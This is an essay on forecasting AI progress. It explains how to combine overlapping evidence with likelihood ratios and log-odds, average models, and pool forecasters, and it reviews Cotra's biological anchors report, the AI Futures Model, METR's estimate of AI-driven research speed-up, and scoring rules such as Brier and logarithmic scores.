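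AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to prominent optimists. It had settled five predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

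Neither comparison used a representative sample. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in the answer, and the ledger collects the loudest claims, which are likely to be extreme. The two results are also compatible, because company leaders can be right about the direction of progress and still set most of their dates too early, while forecasting panels set theirs too late. Stretching an insider's timetable by a factor of two or three is reasonable for the next year or two. That factor comes from a period of unusually fast progress, so a slower period may require a larger one.

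### Investment as evidence

Sarma and colleagues write that capital investment "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game." Investment is direct evidence for the inputs claim, since the money pays for the chips, but it is much weaker evidence for the other two claims.

Investors may have seen unreleased models or confidential sales figures, in which case their investments reflect private knowledge. But most of them also read the public charts and listen to the people who run the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts based on compute increasingly shape investment. A forecast of rapid progress can persuade investors to build data centres, and if other forecasters then cite those data centres as a reason to expect rapid progress, they count the original forecast twice. The new data centres do make better models possible, so the forecast can help bring about the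 progress it predicted, but that doesn't show that the forecaster had any insight.

A large investment also doesn't require much confidence. A company that risks $500 billion for a chance to gain $10 trillion needs only a 5 percent chance of success to break even on average. It may accept worse odds if it fears that a competitor will otherwise take its existing business. So a forecaster can't infer how likely investors think success is from the size of their investment without knowing what they expect to win and what they fear to lose.

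Revenue is better evidence, since customers mostly pay for what a model can do today. It comes from a different source than the scaling charts, and it would have fallen short of expectations if the models had improved only on tests. But it shows only that models are useful now, not whether the method can reach general ability.

### Five arguments from one trend

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new piece of evidence is still surprising to the same degree after the earlier ones are known. The general rule for two observations, A and B, is:

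ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

On the tournament's AI questions, the specialists gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than expected after 2022. Anyone who knew that models had beaten expectations on MATH would have expected the same on MMLU. The four results together are therefore closer to one observation with a ratio of about 3.

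The case for scaling has the same problem. A supporter might cite METR's rising time horizons, the shift to earlier dates in expert surveys and prediction markets, growing investment and the confidence of company leaders. People who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build compute-based models all follow the same releases and charts, yet Sarma and colleagues call the three approaches independent and say that their agreement strengthens the signal.

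Suppose each of the five arguments, considered alone, has a ratio of 2. Take the surveys as an example. An earlier median might have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. But once everyone has seen METR's chart, researchers will probably move their dates earlier whether or not the trend will last. The two probabilities might then be 0.88 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.1. The result depends greatly on how the forecaster treats this overlap:

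| Treatment of the five arguments | Combined ratio | An even forecast rises to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent arguments | 32 | 97% |
| One trend, and four arguments that each add a ratio of 1.1 | 2.9 | 75% |
| One trend, and four arguments that add nothing | 2 | 67% |

The forecaster who says 97 percent has no more information than the one who says 75 percent. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to the future, the other four arguments weaken along with the first.

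Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. In late 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters all published stories about disappointing training runs, and GPT-4.5's reception soon seemed to confirm them. Treating these four items as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, would give a combined ratio of 81 to 1 against further gains from pretraining. But they all concerned one slowdown, partly at the same companies, and some of the reporters may have spoken to the same employees.

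### Grouping arguments by source

A forecaster can find where arguments overlap by asking what discovery would most weaken each one. Arguments that the same discovery would most weaken belong in one group. The strongest argument in each group keeps its full likelihood ratio, and the others count only for the evidence they add to it.

Several arguments about the sufficiency claim need this treatment. Models' success on tests they once failed had a ratio of 1.5 in favour, and the mathematical proofs had 1.3. Both reflect how well reinforcement learning works when a computer can check the answer. On the other side, METR's trial with programmers and the data on code review had a ratio of 1.2 against, and so did the research agents' trouble with feedback together with the errors on easy questions. Both mostly show that models do worse on long or messy work than on tests. If the second argument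 in each group adds a ratio of 1.1, the totals change as follows:

| Source of the evidence | Multiplied separately | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success where a computer can check the answer | 1.95 in favour | 1.65 in favour |
| Difficulty with long or messy work | 1.44 against | 1.32 against |
| Both together | 1.35 in favour | 1.25 in favour |

Grouping makes little difference here because it weakens both sides. It matters most when one side has many more versions of the same argument, which often happens when one camp publishes more than the other.

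Expert forecasts overlap with nearly all the other evidence, because the experts have already considered most of the public arguments. LEAP's panelists knew about reasoning models, METR's trend and the programmers' trial when they answered in spring 2026, but they didn't know about the autumn's proofs or GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games. A forecaster who uses the panel's answer as her starting probability should update it only on what the panelists couldn't have known. If she starts from a different probability and works through the arguments herself, she can treat the panel's view as further evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

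## Combining everything into one probability

After grouping her evidence, a forecaster still has to combine the groups into one probability. She can add up the evidence, multiply the probabilities of the steps in an argument, average over rival models, or pool other people's forecasts. Each method has a simple formula, but each can go wrong in a different way.

### Adding up evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition:

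log(odds afterwards) = log(odds beforehand) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

The returns claim started at 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. The faster fall in pretraining loss had a ratio of 1.3, which adds 0.26. The expert panel's expectation of a slowdown had a ratio of 1.1 against, which subtracts 0.10. The total is 1.27, or odds of about 3.5 to 1, which is 78 percent. A piece of evidence adds or subtracts the same amount on this scale whatever the starting probability, so it is easy to compare how much each input matters. Here the starting point counts for about four times as much as the loss curve.

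The usual mistake is counting overlapping evidence twice. Grouping the evidence helps with that, but it doesn't correct a bias shared by all the likelihood ratios, which are one person's guesses. If someone who believes scaling will continue overstates each of ten ratios by 20 percent, the combined error is a factor of about 6, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 86 percent. I would therefore trust an estimate based on a few large considerations more than one based on many small ones.

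### Multiplying the steps of an argument

If a conclusion needs several things to be true, its probability is a product:

P(all three) = P(inputs) × P(returns, given inputs) × P(sufficiency, given both)

If someone uses 40 percent for the inputs claim, 78 percent for returns and 60 percent for sufficiency, the product is 19 percent. This is not necessarily the probability of the sufficiency claim.

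That number is too low, partly because 78 percent is not a conditional probability. Companies are unlikely to pay for a training run of 10²⁹ operations unless smaller ones have produced good returns, so if the inputs claim is true, the returns claim probably is too. With 90 and 70 percent for the last two steps, the product rises to 25 percent. The error grows with the number of steps, so dividing any claim into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent, but if the right conditional probability for each is 97 percent, they give 74 percent.

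The product also covers only one route. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so today's methods might match professionals even if nobody does a run of 10²⁹. If there is a 30 percent chance of that when the inputs claim is false, the second route adds 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points, which brings the total to 43 percent, more than twice the original answer.

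### Averaging over rival models

A forecaster who can't decide between several models can give each a weight and average their forecasts:

forecast = (weight 1 × forecast 1) + (weight 2 × forecast 2) + …

When a result arrives, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose that in January 2026 she was considering three curves for METR's time horizon. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The weights and probabilities here are invented:

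| Curve | Weight before | Chance it gave to 10 hours or more in February | Weight after | Chance it gives to 20 hours by year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels off near 5 hours | 30% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Doubles every seven months | 50% | 10% | 43% | 30% |
| Doubles every four months | 20% | 30% | 52% | 85% |

The flattening curve loses most of its weight, and her forecast of reaching 20 hours by the end of the year rises from 32 to 57 percent. The result was unlikely under every curve, but the weights changed because it was much less likely under some than under others.

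A weakness of this method is that the weights always add up to 100 percent, so if every model is wrong, the least bad one ends up with nearly all the weight and looks well confirmed. A forecaster should keep some weight for "none of these" and avoid giving any model a weight of zero, because no later result can raise a zero weight.

### Pooling forecasters

If one forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.3, the average is 0.60. The alternative is to average their odds by taking the geometric mean, which for n people is:

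pooled odds = (odds 1 × odds 2 × … × odds n)^(1/n)

Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 correspond to odds of 9 and 0.43. The geometric mean of those odds is 1.96, or a probability of about 0.66, while the plain average of the two probabilities is 0.6. The two methods differ more when one forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 0.999 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.75 and averaging the odds gives 0.97. Averaging odds therefore suits forecasters whose confidence has a good record, but a single forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero.

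Averaging people's probabilities fails when they hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so both move to 80 percent. If their evidence is independent, someone who knew all of it would say 94 percent, but any average of their forecasts is still 80 percent. If they both read the same blog post, 80 percent is right. Interpreting the average therefore requires knowing where the opinions came from.

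### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was probably the most careful AI forecast of its time, and its record shows the strengths and limits of structured forecasting. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons with the human brain. Epoch AI summarises the six anchors she used, their typical requirements with 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave each:

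| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these, because the true figure is higher | – | 10% |

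For the three brain-sized networks, "tasks" refers to how much data it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. This ranges from a second of experience to decades.

Cotra then projected how fast developers could afford more compute. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years, that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that spending on a training run would rise until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Averaging over the anchors gave a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

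In his Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits the report with foreseeing that compute would drive progress and roughly how much companies would spend. He blames the late date mainly on Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about 200 percent. This and smaller errors in the same direction led Cotra to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

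A rough calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, which left it 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium anchor. Covering that distance would take until about 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year, or until 2031 at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic gain gives about 2033. Alexander cites a fuller recalculation, using a 2023 update to the model, that gives 2030.

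Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came from essentially one study, which measured the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three newer estimates for language models, in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

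Cotra considered the length of the tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty. By the same rough calculation, going from the short to the long anchor delays the date by nine years, and correcting the algorithmic gain brings it forward by about eight. Although these effects are similar in size, the model spread its probability widely over task length and held the algorithmic gain almost fixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this about two years later, and Alexander thinks he was right. The smooth curve over the whole century left out a doubt that Cotra had stated in the text, even though it looked like a full account of her uncertainty.

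A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspects, less charitably, that social pressure had more or less determined the answer in advance, and that if the algorithmic parameter had been higher, Cotra would have adjusted another one to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed, so she had little freedom to choose. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra later moved her date to 2040, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher algorithmic gain. I find Alexander's explanation of the original error more convincing, but the exchange is still a good reason to choose the inputs before looking at the output.

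In the retrospective, Alexander can only judge the 2050 date against what people now expect, since nobody has built transformative AI yet. The growth rates were measurably wrong, but the date has not been tested. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a source of rough limits, which is a fairer use of it. Even so, one badly chosen growth rate can put those limits in the wrong place.

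Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that if today's methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander writes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. The reasoning was still sound, because a forecast based only on today's methods again leaves out a second route, the discovery of better ones.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a more elaborate successor model. It simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI and has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That paper offers an alternative with eight parameters, which gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research.

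The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research in the meantime was lower. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

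In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the speed-up method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2-fold, the date moves to about May 2029.

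Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. He says he chose the parameters without working out the results first, but they all came from his judgment, so the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people would be. Brendan Halstead instead adjusted the model's forecast, lowering the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 percent to 60 percent because of what the model might be missing.

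METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

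The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, which is a strict form of model averaging. The filtered model's median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. After also considering simpler models, all the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

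Filtering treats the estimate as if it were certain. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. Starting from 4 percent, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is real only to 17 percent. Reaching 50 percent would require METR to be 24 times as likely to report it if it was real. Lifland and colleagues can reasonably reply that the result made them distrust the model's 4 percent, and they do discuss where the model may have gone wrong. But that also gives them less reason to trust the futures that survive the filter, since these come from the same model.

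The evidence is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration may just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which came later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling the usual growth in that power would speed up progress 1.24-fold without more help from AI. He also doubts the informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about trades like this, and their answers imply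 a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

### A complete forecast

The sufficiency claim is a good test for these methods because people disagree about it most. For it to hold, AI built with today's methods must match paid professionals on more than half of a sample of computer-based projects, in a blind comparison by the end of 2035. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The default estimate comes from the expert panel LEAP, whose answers imply a probability of about 15 percent by the end of 2035 for a much harder standard. Allowing for the easier standard used here doubles this to 30 percent. The panel has also underestimated the speed of progress on questions with dates. In the same survey, METR's 80 percent horizon had nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast before the survey closed. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panelists, expected models to score 32 percent on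 the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 40 percent a year early. These underestimates justify raising the starting probability to about 40 percent.

The panelists answered in spring 2026, so only later evidence counts:

- **Success where a computer can check the answer.** This group contains the autumn's mathematical proofs and GPT-6 Astra's mastery of unfamiliar games. A ratio of 1.5 in favour seems fair.
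- **Trouble with long or messy work.** Models still make mistakes on easy questions, and research agents use feedback badly. Naam also calculates that, at 80 percent success, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Together these get a ratio of 1.3 against.
- **Faster AI research.** If METR's estimate is roughly right, the years to 2035 will contain more progress than the panel assumed. The doubts about its cause keep the ratio down to 1.3 in favour.

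The odds rise from 0.67 to 1, so the probability that such a system exists by the deadline is 50 percent. Somebody must also run the comparison and publish it, or the claim counts as false. If the chance of that is 90 percent, the probability that the claim counts as true is 45 percent.

A sceptic and a believer can do the same calculation with their own inputs:

| Input | Sceptic | Middle | Believer |
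| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Success where a computer can check | 1.2 for | 1.5 for | 1.8 for |
| Trouble with long or messy work | 1.5 against | 1.3 against | 1.1 against |
| Faster AI research | 1.1 for | 1.3 for | 1.6 for |
| Such a system exists by the deadline | 9% | 50% | 86% |
| Somebody runs and publishes the comparison | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Final probability | 7% | 45% | 82% |

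The sceptic starts from the panel's 15 percent. She does not adjust it for the easier standard, but she lowers it because it includes methods other than today's, which the claim excludes. She gives little weight to faster AI research because she agrees with Tadepalli that METR's report does not address whether automating AI research leads to expertise in other fields. The believer starts from Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 estimate of a 70 percent chance that scaling reaches AGI by 2040, and assumes that the earlier deadline and the easier standard cancel out. He gives much more weight to faster AI research, as does Cotra (2026), who writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

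Because log odds add, the gap between the sceptic and the believer can be divided exactly into its sources. Before the question of publication is considered, their log odds differ by 4.1. Their starting probabilities account for 3.0 of this, or about three quarters. Adopting the believer's starting probability while keeping her other inputs would raise the sceptic's answer from 7 to 54 percent, whereas adopting only his three likelihood ratios would raise it to 18 percent.

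They could therefore argue about the proofs and METR's report for a long time without getting much closer to agreement. Their starting points differ mostly over an older question, whether skills that models learn on tasks with checkable answers carry over to tasks without them. One reason the skills might not carry over, which Tadepalli mentions, is that companies may struggle to collect training data outside AI research. Evidence on that question would do more to bring the two together than another mathematical proof.

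### How wide the range should be

For the middle forecast, another reasonable person might start anywhere from 25 to 55 percent and choose somewhat different ratios. If the errors in these inputs are independent, the answer would usually fall between about 30 and 60 percent. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be as low as 22 or as high as 66. Cotra's 2020 errors were all in the same direction, so it is safer to report 45 percent with a range of 25 to 65. The range shows how much reasonable people's estimates could differ, but 45 percent is still the number to use for a bet.

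In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini, a computer scientist who was then about to join Anthropic, argues for wide margins of error. He would not have been surprised if, within three to five years, language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He thought something in between was more likely than either extreme.

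Carlini's main reason is that nobody can point to a law of nature that limits language models. We know why a taller tower won't reach the moon, but the limits people propose for AI are assumptions, and models keep exceeding them. On the other hand, technologies scaled up over many orders of magnitude usually run into problems nobody foresaw. He believed that something fundamental would eventually get in the way of exponential growth, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

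His example of a trend that ended for an unexpected reason is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years from 1958 and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a moon base. Five years later the share had halved, and it never recovered. The rockets still worked, but going to the moon earned no money and the public had become less willing to pay for it.

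Carlini also points out that until about 2021 he wrongly thought language models were toys with no practical use. This is a good argument for humility, but a margin of error should shrink as evidence comes in. In March 2025 he suggested that generating new knowledge was maybe the last barrier he could think of that models might never cross. Models crossed it with the proofs of autumn 2026. A plateau at the level of early 2025 is no longer possible, so the low end of his forecast now has to start much higher.

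Margins can also be too wide. A forecast of "between 5 and 95 percent" can't be wrong, and it can't help anyone decide anything.

### Why ignorance does not mean 50 percent

Someone who feels unable to judge a claim may settle on 50 percent as the neutral answer. But great uncertainty about a quantity still implies quite different probabilities for different thresholds. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for METR's time horizon at the end of 2028 is 1,000 hours, and she is 80 percent sure only that it will be between 100 and 10,000. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her forecasts are:

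| Horizon by the end of 2028 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| At least 100 hours | 90% |
| At least 320 hours | 74% |
| At least 1,000 hours | 50% |
| At least 30,000 hours | 3% |

She is equally ignorant in every row, but answering 50 percent to all four questions would rule out a horizon between 100 and 30,000 hours.

Treating the possibilities as equally likely has a similar problem, because the result depends on how the forecaster divides them. In a discussion below his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that if AI progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, the chance of AGI within five to ten years is 66 percent. A pessimist could divide "slower" into a mild slowdown, a severe slowdown and a complete stall, and treat all five outcomes as equally likely. The chance of staying on trend or going faster would then be only 40 percent, though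 nothing about AI has changed. A forecaster who relies on either number therefore needs a reason for dividing the possibilities that way.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Carlini suggests that people who believe in a fundamental limit should commit now to a specific line and admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for governments, which would reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI completed several-week software projects by itself or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

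Such commitments are more useful with probabilities attached, as in this illustrative list for the sufficiency claim at 45 percent:

| Observation | Chance if true | Chance if false | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR reports a horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2027 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| By the end of 2027, a randomised trial finds that AI saves expert programmers at least 30 percent of their time on real projects | 70% | 40% | 59% | 29% |
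| By the end of 2028, AI matches paid professionals on a quarter of week-long legal and accounting projects in a blind comparison | 60% | 20% | 71% | 29% |

Longer horizons on METR's tasks would raise the forecast by only five points, because people on both sides expect them. Success on the legal and accounting projects would raise it by 26 points, because it would show that skills carry over to work a computer can't grade. These observations overlap, so if two of them happen, the forecaster should re-estimate the second one's probabilities given the first. If nobody runs the trial or the comparison, she has learned much less than the last column implies and should barely change her forecast.

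A written list also guards against overreacting. After METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned her forecast of about 24 hours for the end of 2026 and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on its new tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was surprising, but its confidence interval was very wide. Someone who had decided beforehand how much weight to give such an uncertain measurement would probably have changed their forecast less.

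Dated predictions let a forecaster check a forecast's accuracy long before the final deadline. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with the data and found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. They could measure the size and direction of the error because they had published numbers for each period.

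Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule measures how good the forecast was. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared error used earlier to grade the LEAP panelists. Another is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. These are the scores for the three forecasts of the sufficiency claim:

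| Forecast | Brier if true | Brier if false | Logarithmic if true | Logarithmic if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| Middle, 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Believer, 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.71 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70 percent but reports 90 can expect a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect from reporting 70. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. This makes the Brier score more forgiving for a beginner who sometimes rounds to 0 or 100 percent.

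An advantage of the logarithmic score is that it uses the same units as the evidence. If the claim turns out true, the believer outscores the sceptic by 2.46, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio of about 12. An observer who had trusted them equally should then favour the believer by about 12 to 1 on questions of this kind. If the claim turns out false, the observer should favour the sceptic by about 5 to 1.
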